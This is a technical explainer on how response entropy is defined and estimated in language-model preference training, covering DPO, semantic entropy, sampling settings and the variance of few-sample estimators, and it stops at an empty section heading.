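# Estimating Response Entropy in Language Model Preference Training with Few Samples

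## Response entropy and preference training: the background

Response entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the responses it could give to a prompt. It is low when the model nearly always answers in the same words and high when thousands of answers are roughly equally likely. Training on human preferences moves probability from some responses to others, and the people who do this training want to know how much variety remains afterwards. A realistic model has far too many possible responses for them to compute the entropy exactly, so they estimate it from a handful of sampled responses or from a few very probable ones.

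### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate a response, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, runs the model again, and carries on until the draw is a special end-of-text token. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, put this formally: a language model is a probability distribution over all finite strings of tokens, and the probability of a string is the product of its next-token probabilities, including the probability of stopping where it stops. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ (the last one being the end marker),

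$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so people take logarithms and add. Minus the log of $p(y \mid x)$ is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the response: large for an unlikely response, near zero for an almost certain one.

Take a toy model small enough to check by hand. Its first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are two possible continuations, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. After B there are four, each with probability 1/4. Then the response ends. That makes six possible responses:

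| Response | Probability | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 | 0.916 |
| A2 | 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 | 1.609 |
| B1, B2, B3, B4 | 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 each | 2.303 each |

### Response entropy and the effective number of responses

Response entropy is the average NLL over all responses, each weighted by its own probability:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the toy model, the sum is 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 4 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 1.609 nats.

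Entropy in nats is hard to picture, but its exponential can be read as an effective number of responses. The toy model's entropy is exactly $\log 5 \approx 1.609$ nats, so its effective number of responses is 5, and a model with five equally likely responses would have the same entropy. The toy model has six responses, but the effective number is lower because their probabilities are uneven. It would be six if all the responses were equally likely, and one if a single response had all the probability.

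The same number comes out token by token. Call the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, given the text so far, the token entropy. For the first token of the toy model it is 0.673 nats. After A it is 0.637, and after B it is $\log 4 = 1.386$. The model reaches A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so the second position contributes 0.6 × 0.637 = 0.382 and 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.555. The end of the response is certain and contributes nothing. The total, 0.673 + 0.382 + 0.555, is again 1.609 once the rounding is undone. This is the chain rule of entropy:

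$$H(x) = \sum_{t \ge 1} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\,H(Y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big].$$

Response entropy is the sum, over all positions, of the average token entropy at each position. The average covers every possible beginning of the response up to that position, weighted by how often the model produces it. A position after the end of a response counts as zero.

This definition causes two problems later. Longer responses add more terms to the sum, so a model can raise its entropy just by writing more, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out. The definition also counts two wordings of the same answer as different responses, which semantic entropy, a related quantity, is meant to correct.

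### Why nobody adds it up in full

Six responses fit in a table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the strings of exactly 100 tokens number $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$, and lengths vary as well. With no limit on length the set of strings is infinite, which is why Amini and colleagues conclude that one cannot in general expect an exact sum over all of them in finite time. (Their subject is the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, but the obstacle is the same sum.)

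When answers are short, a short list of sensible responses sometimes covers nearly all of the probability, and the rest of those strings are gibberish with negligible probability. Longer text has too many plausible responses for a short list, even when the model is very predictable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports an average of about 1.2 effective choices per token for aligned Llama models, where 1 would mean no choice at all. If that average held over 100 tokens, the effective number of responses would be $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million.

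The chain rule does not avoid the problem. For the toy model, it requires three next-token distributions (at the start, after A and after B). At position $t$ of a real response, it requires one for each of the $100{,}000^{\,t-1}$ possible beginnings.

The probability of a given response and the token entropy at each of its positions still take little compute to calculate. A single pass through the model produces the next-token distribution at every position, and adding the log-probabilities of the tokens that occur gives the log-probability of the response. The token entropy at each position is a sum over one vocabulary, and *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes computing it directly from the model's logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Both quantities are exact for any single response. The only difficulty is the number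 of possible responses, and every estimator of response entropy is a way of choosing a few of them and reasoning about the rest.

### From a base model to preference pairs

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token on a large body of text. A base model continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes their usual sequence. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference training then uses pairs of responses, each with a judgment about which is better. A further round of reinforcement learning often follows, on tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as a mathematical answer or a software test.

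A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To turn such pairs into something trainable, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

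If two responses to a prompt have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes this in two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model to the labelled pairs, then train the language model to produce responses that score well on it. Left to itself the second step would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the model for leaving its starting point. The procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, includes a penalty at each token for departing from the SFT model. Writing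 $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen reference model, the objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Split the logarithm and response entropy turns up inside the objective:

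$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \beta\,H_\pi(x) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is what *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) means when it says the KL term acts as an entropy bonus and deters the model from collapsing to a single mode. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) similarly explains that the penalised reward favours responses that are likely under the reference model and unlikely under the model in training. The bonus is limited, though, because with no reward the best policy is the reference model itself. The penalty therefore pulls towards the reference model's entropy, even if SFT has already made that entropy low.

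### The optimal policy and DPO

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work and build on:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

We get the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then dividing by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

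Applying it to the toy model, with a reward of 1 for A1 and 0 for every other response, raises the probability of A1 from 0.4 to 0.644 at $\beta = 1$ and lowers the effective number of responses from 5 to 3.34. At $\beta = 0.5$, A1 reaches 0.831 and the effective number is 2.05. If the reward goes instead to B1, which starts with probability 0.1, then at $\beta = 1$ B1 rises to 0.232 and the effective number rises slightly, to 5.14, because the extra probability makes the distribution more even. The objective therefore does not guarantee that entropy falls.

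Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same policy without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the solution above and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

$Z(x)$ is another sum over all possible responses, as hopeless to compute as the entropy. But it is the same for both members of a preference pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs four numbers per pair, namely the probabilities of the two responses under the two models:

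$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

These quantities take little compute to obtain. According to *WildTrace* (2026), current recipes typically apply DPO after SFT and usually use the SFT model as the reference.

This simplification means that the DPO loss can leave a policy's entropy undetermined. Suppose the toy model's preference data only ever compare A1 with A2, that labellers choose A1 73% of the time, and that $\beta = 0.5$. The loss is lowest when A1 is about 14.8 times as probable as A2, up from twice as probable in the reference. The loss contains no term for B1 to B4, so two models with this ratio have identical losses even if one puts 0.9 of its probability on the A responses and the other puts 0.1 there. If the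 B responses stay equally likely among themselves, the chain rule gives about 2.0 effective responses for the first model and 4.9 for the second. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. RLHF and DPO share the optimal policy above, but DPO has many other minimisers because it leaves the policy free on responses that never occur in the data. The minimiser that a training run reaches depends on where the model started and on how its parameters tie responses together. The resulting entropy has to be measured because it can't be determined from the loss or the data.

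### What trainers want the number for

An obvious use of entropy estimates is to detect lost diversity. Rafailov and colleagues say that one purpose of the KL penalty is to prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers, but whether it worked can only be checked by measuring. The worry is reasonable, since the Llama models with 1.2 effective choices per token have base versions with about 12.

Trainers also monitor entropy during training, because it can fall too low or rise too high. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models by reinforcement learning, describes adding an entropy bonus to keep a 3-billion-parameter model exploring. With the same bonus coefficient, entropy dropped on mathematics data but rose sharply on mathematics and code together. The two failures would have been hard to tell apart without tracking entropy. The team got better results by loosening the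 upper limit on how far one update may raise a token's probability.

Choosing which prompts to send for labelling depends more on few-sample estimates than any other use of response entropy. Labels are expensive, and a label may improve the model more on a prompt where the model is unsure of its response. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) built a DPO loop on that idea in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They estimate each prompt's response entropy, which they call predictive entropy, as the mean NLL of eight sampled responses, and prefer prompts where it is high. Another criterion, preference certainty, favours pairs of responses whose rewards, as implied by the DPO formula, are far apart, because a confident ranking that turns out wrong produces a large correction. A combined version filters by entropy first. On a Reddit summarisation task, this combined version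 ranked 8,192 prompts in each round to pick 128 pairs for labelling. At eight samples per prompt, that required generating 65,536 responses per round.

Selecting prompts by entropy alone gave little or no benefit over selecting them at random. On the summarising task, with 512 labels and results averaged over nine random seeds, models trained on high-entropy prompts beat the human-written summaries 58% of the time, compared with 56% for random prompts and 60% for preference certainty. The standard errors were about one point. On a film-review task with 256 labels, entropy reached 74%, random choice 76% and certainty 82%. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using certainty by itself, partly because it avoids the need to estimate entropy. They had added the certainty criterion because entropy does not measure how well the model reflects the labeller's preferences, which may explain why entropy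 alone performed poorly.

Later tests have not shown that entropy selection works well, though one gave more favorable results. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) included it as a baseline on three reasoning benchmarks with two models, at 300 labels per round. After four rounds, it beat random selection in five of the six combinations. Most of the leads were small, such as 0.5 points for Llama3-8B on the WebInstruct benchmark and 2.0 on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The largest was 3.7 points, for Qwen3-4B on WebInstruct. The results table has no error bars, so the smaller leads may be noise.

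*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) retested the combination of entropy and reward gap on models of up to 7 billion parameters, drawing fresh responses from the model as it trained. It found no consistent gain in win rate over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The exception was Gemma-2B, a fragile model. When trained for harmlessness on random pairs with one of the judges, it lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because only some seeds collapsed. With active selection, the average change was close to zero. The two criteria were always applied together, so it is unclear which one stabilised the model.

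A poor result for entropy selection could mean that uncertain prompts are no more instructive than others, or that eight samples are too few to find the uncertain ones. Comparing win rates cannot distinguish these explanations.

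## Deciding which entropy to measure

A third possibility is that the eight samples estimated the wrong quantity. Muldrew and colleagues scored prompts by the negative log-likelihood of whole responses, so a prompt that calls for a long answer tends to score higher than one that calls for a short answer, even if the model's answer is no more uncertain. Papers on preference training use "entropy" for several quantities, which can move in opposite directions on the same model, so trainers need to pick one before sampling.

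### Total entropy or entropy per token

Suppose a model writes 200-token responses with an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token, for a response entropy of 100 nats. After preference training, it writes 300-token responses at 0.4 nats per token, for a response entropy of 120 nats. Response entropy has risen by 20 nats, so the effective number of responses has grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. But per-token entropy has fallen by a fifth, reducing the effective number of next-token choices from 1.65 to 1.49. Two trainers could therefore correctly report opposite changes in variety, depending on which entropy they measured.

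The total entropy is the entropy of the model's actual distribution over responses, and it is the one in the KL penalty, but it largely tracks length. Dividing by length makes short and long responses comparable, but the result no longer has a clear meaning. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) describes the length-normalised probability of a response as heuristic. It isn't a probability, since the normalised values for the toy model's six responses, each three tokens long including the end marker, add up to 3.18 instead of 1.

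Dividing by length does not remove the effect of length. *LLM Probability Concentration* tracks the branching factor, the exponential of entropy per token, over successive stretches of five tokens, and in most cases it falls as the response goes on. A model that writes more will usually have a lower average for that reason alone. In the example, the trained model might have kept its 0.5 nats per token over the first 200 tokens and added 100 more predictable ones at 0.2 nats each, or it might have dropped to 0.4 throughout. Both cases give 120 nats in total and 0.4 per token. The first 200 tokens carry 100 nats in the first case and 80 in the second, so comparing entropy at equal positions distinguishes them.

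The measured effect of alignment depends a good deal on position. *LLM Probability Concentration* reports that alignment reduces the branching factor, or effective number of choices, from 12 to 1.2 at the opening positions. Over whole responses, the reduction is by a factor of 2 to 5.

### Two ways of dividing by length

Entropy per token is ambiguous when responses differ in length. Suppose half of a model's responses are 10 tokens long at 1 nat per token, and the other half are 190 tokens long at 0.2 nats per token. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.6 nats per token. Dividing the average total entropy, (10 + 38)/2 = 24 nats, by the average length of 100 tokens gives 0.24 nats per token.

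Averaging ratios gives each response equal weight, while dividing totals gives each token equal weight. Multiplying by average length recovers response entropy only if the figure came from dividing totals (0.24 × 100 = 24, whereas averaging ratios gives 0.6 × 100 = 60). Averaging ratios still seems to be common. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines policy entropy that way in a study of reinforcement learning that uses a model's own confidence as the reward. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) likewise divides the log-probability of each response by its length.

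*LLM Probability Concentration* uses a third denominator in its definition and the average of ratios in its estimator. The definition pads every response to a fixed maximum length with end markers that have probability 1, then divides the total entropy by that maximum. The estimator divides each sampled response's total by its actual length. With a maximum of 512 tokens, the example would come to 24/512, or 0.047 nats per token, under the definition and 0.6 under the estimator.

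Dividing each response's total by its length can also make two otherwise equal averages differ. Without the division, the NLL of a random response and the sum of token entropies along it both average to the response entropy. Suppose a model stops immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes one word, always the same, and then stops. Its responses are one or two tokens long, counting the end marker. Both averages are 0.325 nats before dividing. After dividing, the NLL average is 0.278 and the token-entropy average is 0.179, because the rare response has both a large NLL and a small divisor. Zhang and colleagues use both versions as rewards, calling them trajectory-level and token-level entropy. The gap should matter little for long responses, since *LLM Probability Concentration* shows that the two length-averaged quantities converge as the text grows on outputs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

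### Wordings, answers or meanings

Suppose someone asks a model when the Berlin Wall fell, and it gives eight equally likely replies: "1989", "In 1989", "It fell in 1989", and five other wordings. Its response entropy is $\log 8 = 2.08$ nats, although it always gives the same answer.

Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings. To estimate it, one samples several responses and compares them in pairs with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text entails another. Two responses belong to the same group if each entails the other. The probability of a group $c$ is the sum over its members, and the entropy is that of the groups:

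$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{y\in c}p(y\mid x),\qquad H_{\text{sem}}(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x).$$

The eight replies about the Wall form a single group with probability 1, so the semantic entropy is zero. If four of them had named 1961 instead, the replies would form two groups of probability 0.5 each, and the semantic entropy would be 0.69 nats, while the wording entropy would still be 2.08 nats.

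By the chain rule, wording entropy equals semantic entropy plus the average entropy of the wordings within a group. In the mixed case, 2.08 = 0.69 + 1.39. For a given model, semantic entropy therefore never exceeds wording entropy, but the two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. A model with only two stock replies, "1989" and "1961", each given half the time, has lower wording entropy than the model that always says 1989 (0.69 against 2.08 nats) but higher semantic entropy (0.69 against zero). Preference training that teaches a house style could greatly reduce wording entropy without changing the model's uncertainty about facts.

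For arithmetic and multiple-choice questions no inference model is necessary. A short program extracts the final answer and groups the responses that match. This is the natural choice when a response consists of hundreds of tokens of working followed by one number, since most of the wording entropy is then in the working. For stories or essays, grouping by meaning breaks down. Two stories hardly ever entail each other, every sample becomes its own group, and the estimate is just the log of the number of samples. (Even where grouping works, counting a few samples tends to underestimate the entropy.)

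When a model writes hidden reasoning $z$ before a visible reply $y$, a trainer can count the reasoning as part of the response, or ignore it and count how often each final answer occurs. Averaging the NLL of the visible tokens alone underestimates the variety of the replies. The probability of a reply is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, $p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$, but the log-probabilities of the visible tokens give only $p(y\mid x,z)$ for the sampled reasoning. For example, suppose the reasoning reaches 7 half the time and 9 half the time, and the model then copies the result into its reply. The visible tokens have an NLL of zero in every sample, but the entropy over answers is 0.69 nats.

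### Which prompts

Response entropy is defined for a single prompt, so a model's response entropy is an average over a set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues average over the training data, which is convenient for monitoring a run. Omura and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each of 200 prompts from the test portion of UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they had trained on. Measuring entropy on held-out prompts of the same kind shows whether the effect of training carries over to prompts the model was not trained on, and using prompts of a different kind would show how far the effect extends.

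Measured entropy can depend as much on the mix of prompts as on the model. Responses vary little when the prompt largely determines the answer, and *LLM Probability Concentration* finds that the amount of information in the prompt mainly sets where the branching factor starts and how fast it declines. An average over factual questions and story prompts will mostly reflect the entropy of the stories.

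The order of averaging and exponentiating also matters. If one prompt has 1 effective response and another has 9, the average is 5. Averaging the two entropies and then taking the exponential gives 3.

### Temperature and truncation

Sampling software usually alters the next-token distribution before drawing from it. Temperature $\tau$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales, so values below 1 shift probability toward the likelier tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-$p$, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches $p$, discards the rest and rescales. Either method produces a different distribution over responses, with its own entropy. At temperature 0.5, the toy model has 4.0 effective responses instead of 5. With top-$p$ at 0.5, it keeps only A and then only A1, so it has one effective response.

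Truncation can remove most of the entropy while removing little of the probability. For example, if a next-token distribution puts 0.9 on one token and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 1,000 others, its entropy is 1.02 nats, of which the unlikely tokens contribute 0.92. Top-$p$ sampling at 0.9 keeps only the most likely token, so the entropy drops to zero. *LLM Probability Concentration* uses this top-$p$ setting at temperature 1 and describes it as mild and close to the full distribution. That may be right for text where the tail is thin, but the paper measures branching factors for the truncated models, and the untruncated ones could be noticeably higher.

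The responses and their probabilities have to come from the same distribution, whichever one a trainer chooses. If software samples from the truncated distribution above but scores the samples with the original probabilities, every token has an NLL of $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$ nats, which is not the entropy of either distribution.

Temperature 1 without truncation is the better choice for finding out what training did to the model, because the DPO loss is computed on those probabilities. The deployment settings are better for finding out how much variety users will see. The two measurements can rank models differently. Omura and colleagues modify DPO by multiplying the entropy part of the KL penalty by a constant $\alpha$. At temperature 1, a smaller $\alpha$ gives lower entropy. But on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the models with smaller $\alpha$ lost less accuracy as the temperature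 rose, and they had higher entropy when compared at settings with equal accuracy.

### Maximum length

Trainers also cap the length of responses, partly because a model occasionally writes thousands of tokens. By the chain rule, a cap at $L$ tokens keeps only the entropy terms for positions 1 to $L$. Their sum is the entropy of the first $L$ tokens, which is never larger than the full response entropy. If a model writes 800 tokens at a steady 0.3 nats per token, the full entropy is 240 nats, and the 512-token cap that Omura and colleagues used reduces it to 154.

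Capping response length does little harm if few responses reach the cap. If training makes responses longer, the cap removes more from the trained model's responses than from the original's and hides part of any rise in total entropy. It also makes per-token entropy too high, because the late tokens it removes tend to be predictable. Discarding unfinished responses is worse because it leaves a sample of short ones. An unfinished solution to a mathematics problem also has no final answer to count. It helps to use the same cap for all models and report the share of responses that reach it.

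### Surface variety

Many papers also report measures computed from the text alone. Distinct-$n$ is the number of different $n$-word sequences in a set of responses divided by the total number of such sequences. Self-BLEU scores each response's overlap with the others using BLEU, a measure from machine translation, and averages the scores. A high value means the responses resemble one another.

These measures can agree with entropy. Omura and colleagues trained models at six values of $\alpha$ and computed entropy per token, Self-BLEU, distinct-1 and distinct-2 on the same responses:

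| $\alpha$ | Entropy per token | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.977 | 0.391 | 0.268 | 0.574 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1.323 | 0.326 | 0.289 | 0.633 |
| 1.2 | 1.718 | 0.252 | 0.313 | 0.690 |

All four measures rank the six models in the same order, but they change by very different amounts. From the lowest $\alpha$ to the highest, entropy rises by 76% and distinct-1 by 17%. Agreement on the order is expected when a single setting makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter, but the measures may not agree on models that differ in other ways.

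Distinct-1, the share of words in a text that are different, tends to fall as responses get longer, even if the model's choices are as open as before, because common words recur in any long text. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, a distinct-1 of 0.83. Written twice, it has five out of twelve, or 0.42. Surface measures also don't capture meaning. "The Wall fell in 1989" and "The Wall fell in 1961" share four words out of five but contradict each other, and two paraphrases of one fact may share almost no words.

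### What access each choice needs

Computing exact token entropies, or recomputing probabilities under another temperature or truncation, requires the full next-token distribution at every position. Anyone who trains a model with DPO has the weights and can compute these distributions. The NLL of a response requires only the log-probability of each token in it. Text alone is enough to estimate the entropy over final answers or semantic groups and to compute surface measures, using frequencies in place of probabilities.

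Some commercial interfaces give partial access, returning the log-probability of each token and of a few alternatives, up to 20 at OpenAI. That is enough to compute NLLs but often not token entropies. If the listed tokens leave out 5% of the probability in a vocabulary of 100,000, that 5% could all be on one token or spread evenly over all the others. The token entropy is then uncertain by up to 0.58 nats, which is more than the entire token entropy of 0.4 nats in the length example.

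In late 2026 the strongest commercial models mostly return only text. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, lists log-probabilities as an optional extra. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability, temperature and top-$p$ settings from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can still return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. Even then, log-probabilities may sometimes be missing. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer's forum post about two older models, reports an empty list of log-probabilities whenever the request fixed the output format, as one would to collect final answers.

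Anthropic's September 2025 documentation listed the log-probability field among those that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignored. That interface returned one response per request, so eight samples took eight requests. The evidence for Google is weaker and older. A user's post, *Get logprobs at output token level*, shows the Gemini interface refusing to return log-probabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but this is little evidence about Google's current models.

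| Purpose | Quantity | Minimum access |
|---|---|---|
| See what training did to the model's distribution | Total response entropy and average length, at temperature 1 without truncation | Log-probabilities of sampled tokens |
| Separate lost variety from a change in length | Token entropy by position | Full next-token probabilities |
| Judge the variety of wording that users get | Response entropy at deployment settings | Probabilities after temperature and truncation |
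| Find questions without a settled answer | Entropy over final answers, or semantic entropy | Text |
| Spot repetitive phrasing | Self-BLEU or distinct-$n$, at matched lengths | Text |

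## Estimating entropy from a few random samples

Response entropy is an average over the model's own distribution. Sampling software draws from that distribution, so a few sampled responses give an estimate without reweighting. The two standard estimators can use the same samples and differ only in the number they compute from each response.

### Two estimators from the same responses

For the sample-average estimator, a trainer draws $M$ responses to a prompt independently, adds up minus the log-probabilities of the tokens in each to get its NLL, and averages:

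$$\hat H_{\text{NLL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big).$$

The token-entropy estimator ignores how likely each drawn token was. At every position the model has produced a whole distribution over the next token. The trainer computes the entropy of that distribution, adds these entropies along the response, and averages the sums:

$$\hat H_{\text{tok}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T_m} H\big(Y_t\mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t}\big).$$

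The drawn tokens still matter, because they decide which distributions the model produces next. In the toy model, which starts with A (0.6) or B (0.4) and then has two continuations after A and four after B, the possible scores in nats are:

| Response | Probability | NLL | Sum of token entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 1.310 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.310 |
| B1, B2, B3, B4 | 0.1 each | 2.303 | 2.059 |

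Weighted by probability, both columns of scores average to 1.609, the true entropy. This holds for any model. For the NLL it is just the definition of response entropy. For the token entropies, consider one position and hold the earlier text fixed. Averaged over the possible next tokens, the NLL of the next token is the token entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\big|\;y_{<t}\big] = H(Y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

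Replacing the left side with the right leaves that position's average contribution unchanged, whatever text came before, so the average contributions still add up to the response entropy. Both estimators are therefore unbiased, meaning that their average over many repetitions of the experiment is the true value, whether $M$ is 1 or 1,000. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the token-entropy estimator whenever the entropy is finite.

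The proof holds only if the responses are drawn at random. Huang and colleagues point this out because they also run their method for adapting a speech recogniser on the output of beam search, which looks for highly probable responses. A search that returned the two most likely toy responses, A1 and A2, would give 1.310 nats every time, so repeating it would not improve the estimate.

### How far off a small sample is

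The variance of a single response's NLL in the toy model is $0.8 \times 0.693^2 = 0.384$, since 80% of responses lie 0.693 nats above or below the mean. The variance of the sum of token entropies is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.750^2 = 0.135$. Averaging $M$ independent responses divides either variance by $M$, and the square root of the result is the standard error, or the typical size of the error. With four samples, the standard errors are 0.31 nats for the sample average and 0.18 for the token-entropy estimator. The sample average would need about 11 responses to be as accurate as the token-entropy estimator is with four.

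Converted to effective responses, the range within one standard error is 3.7 to 6.8 for the sample average and 4.2 to 6.0 for the token entropies, compared with a true value of 5.

Taking the exponential does introduce a bias, and it is upward. With one sampled response, the exponential of the NLL is $1/p(y\mid x)$, and its average is

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{p(y\mid x)},$$

which simply counts the possible responses. The toy model gives 6 instead of 5. With four samples the average is 5.25 (5.09 with token entropies). A real model has an astronomical number of possible responses, nearly all of them gibberish, so an average of exponentials from single samples is worthless. It is much safer to average in nats over all the samples and take the exponential once, at the end.

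### When exact token entropies make things worse

The token-entropy estimator does not always have the lower variance, even though it replaces a random quantity with its exact average. In one counterexample, the model's first token is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. There are four equally likely continuations after A and only one after B, so all five responses have probability 0.2.

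Every response then has an NLL of $\log 5 = 1.609$ nats, so a single sample gives the exact entropy. The sum of token entropies is 1.887 nats after A and 0.500 nats after B. Its mean is also 1.609 nats, but its variance is 0.307, so its average over four samples has a standard error of 0.28 nats.

Drawing B is more surprising than drawing A, but only A leaves a further choice, among four options. These two differences cancel exactly in the NLL. The token-entropy estimator averages out the surprise of the first token but keeps the difference in what follows, so its estimate depends on which token was drawn. A chat model that seldom refuses, and always refuses in the same words, roughly fits this pattern.

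Amini and colleagues state a theorem that seems to rule this out, though for KL divergence rather than entropy. Their estimator of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ replaces each sampled token's log-ratio, $\log p/q$, with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. They claim that the estimator is unbiased when the divergence is finite, and that its variance is no larger than the sample average's when both variances are finite. The first claim is correct, by the argument above.

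The variance claim is false in general, and the five-response model is a counterexample to it as well. Suppose $q$ picks uniformly among the six symbols A, B, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at each of two positions and then stops. Every response has the same log-ratio, $2\log 6 - \log 5 = 1.97$ nats, so the log-ratio has zero variance, while the token-by-token version is 1.70 after A and 3.08 after B. All the quantities are finite, as the theorem requires.

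The error is in how the proof combines positions. The proof relies on Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing an estimator with its average given some partial information. This cannot raise the variance at any single position, but the variance of a sum also includes the covariances between positions, which the replacement can raise or lower. The proof introduces an independent copy of the response for each position and later swaps all of them for one shared response, as if the covariances were zero.

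*Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) states that the ordering does not hold in general. Two of the three original authors, Vieira and Cotterell, wrote this later paper with new co-authors.

The exact, token-by-token version usually makes the estimate less variable. Amini and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a GPT-2 model before and after DPO training on film reviews, drawing 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one sample, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for the sample average and 0.11 for the token-by-token version. With ten samples, it was 0.05 for the sample average and 0.03 for the token-by-token version.

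Re and colleagues tested eight pairs of models and seven quantities, including entropy. The token-by-token estimate had lower variance in all 56 combinations, but the variance ratio ranged from 0.058, a seventeenfold reduction in the samples needed, to 0.987, almost no reduction. The largest reductions came from comparing two nearly identical models from successive rounds of Gemma-2 training. Entropy involves only one model, so reductions of that kind are unlikely.

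The KL results were less uniform for individual prompts. Plain sampling had lower variance on 1.5% of the 4,096 prompts overall, and on 12.3% of the prompts for Tülu-3, an openly released chat model.

### A weighted combination

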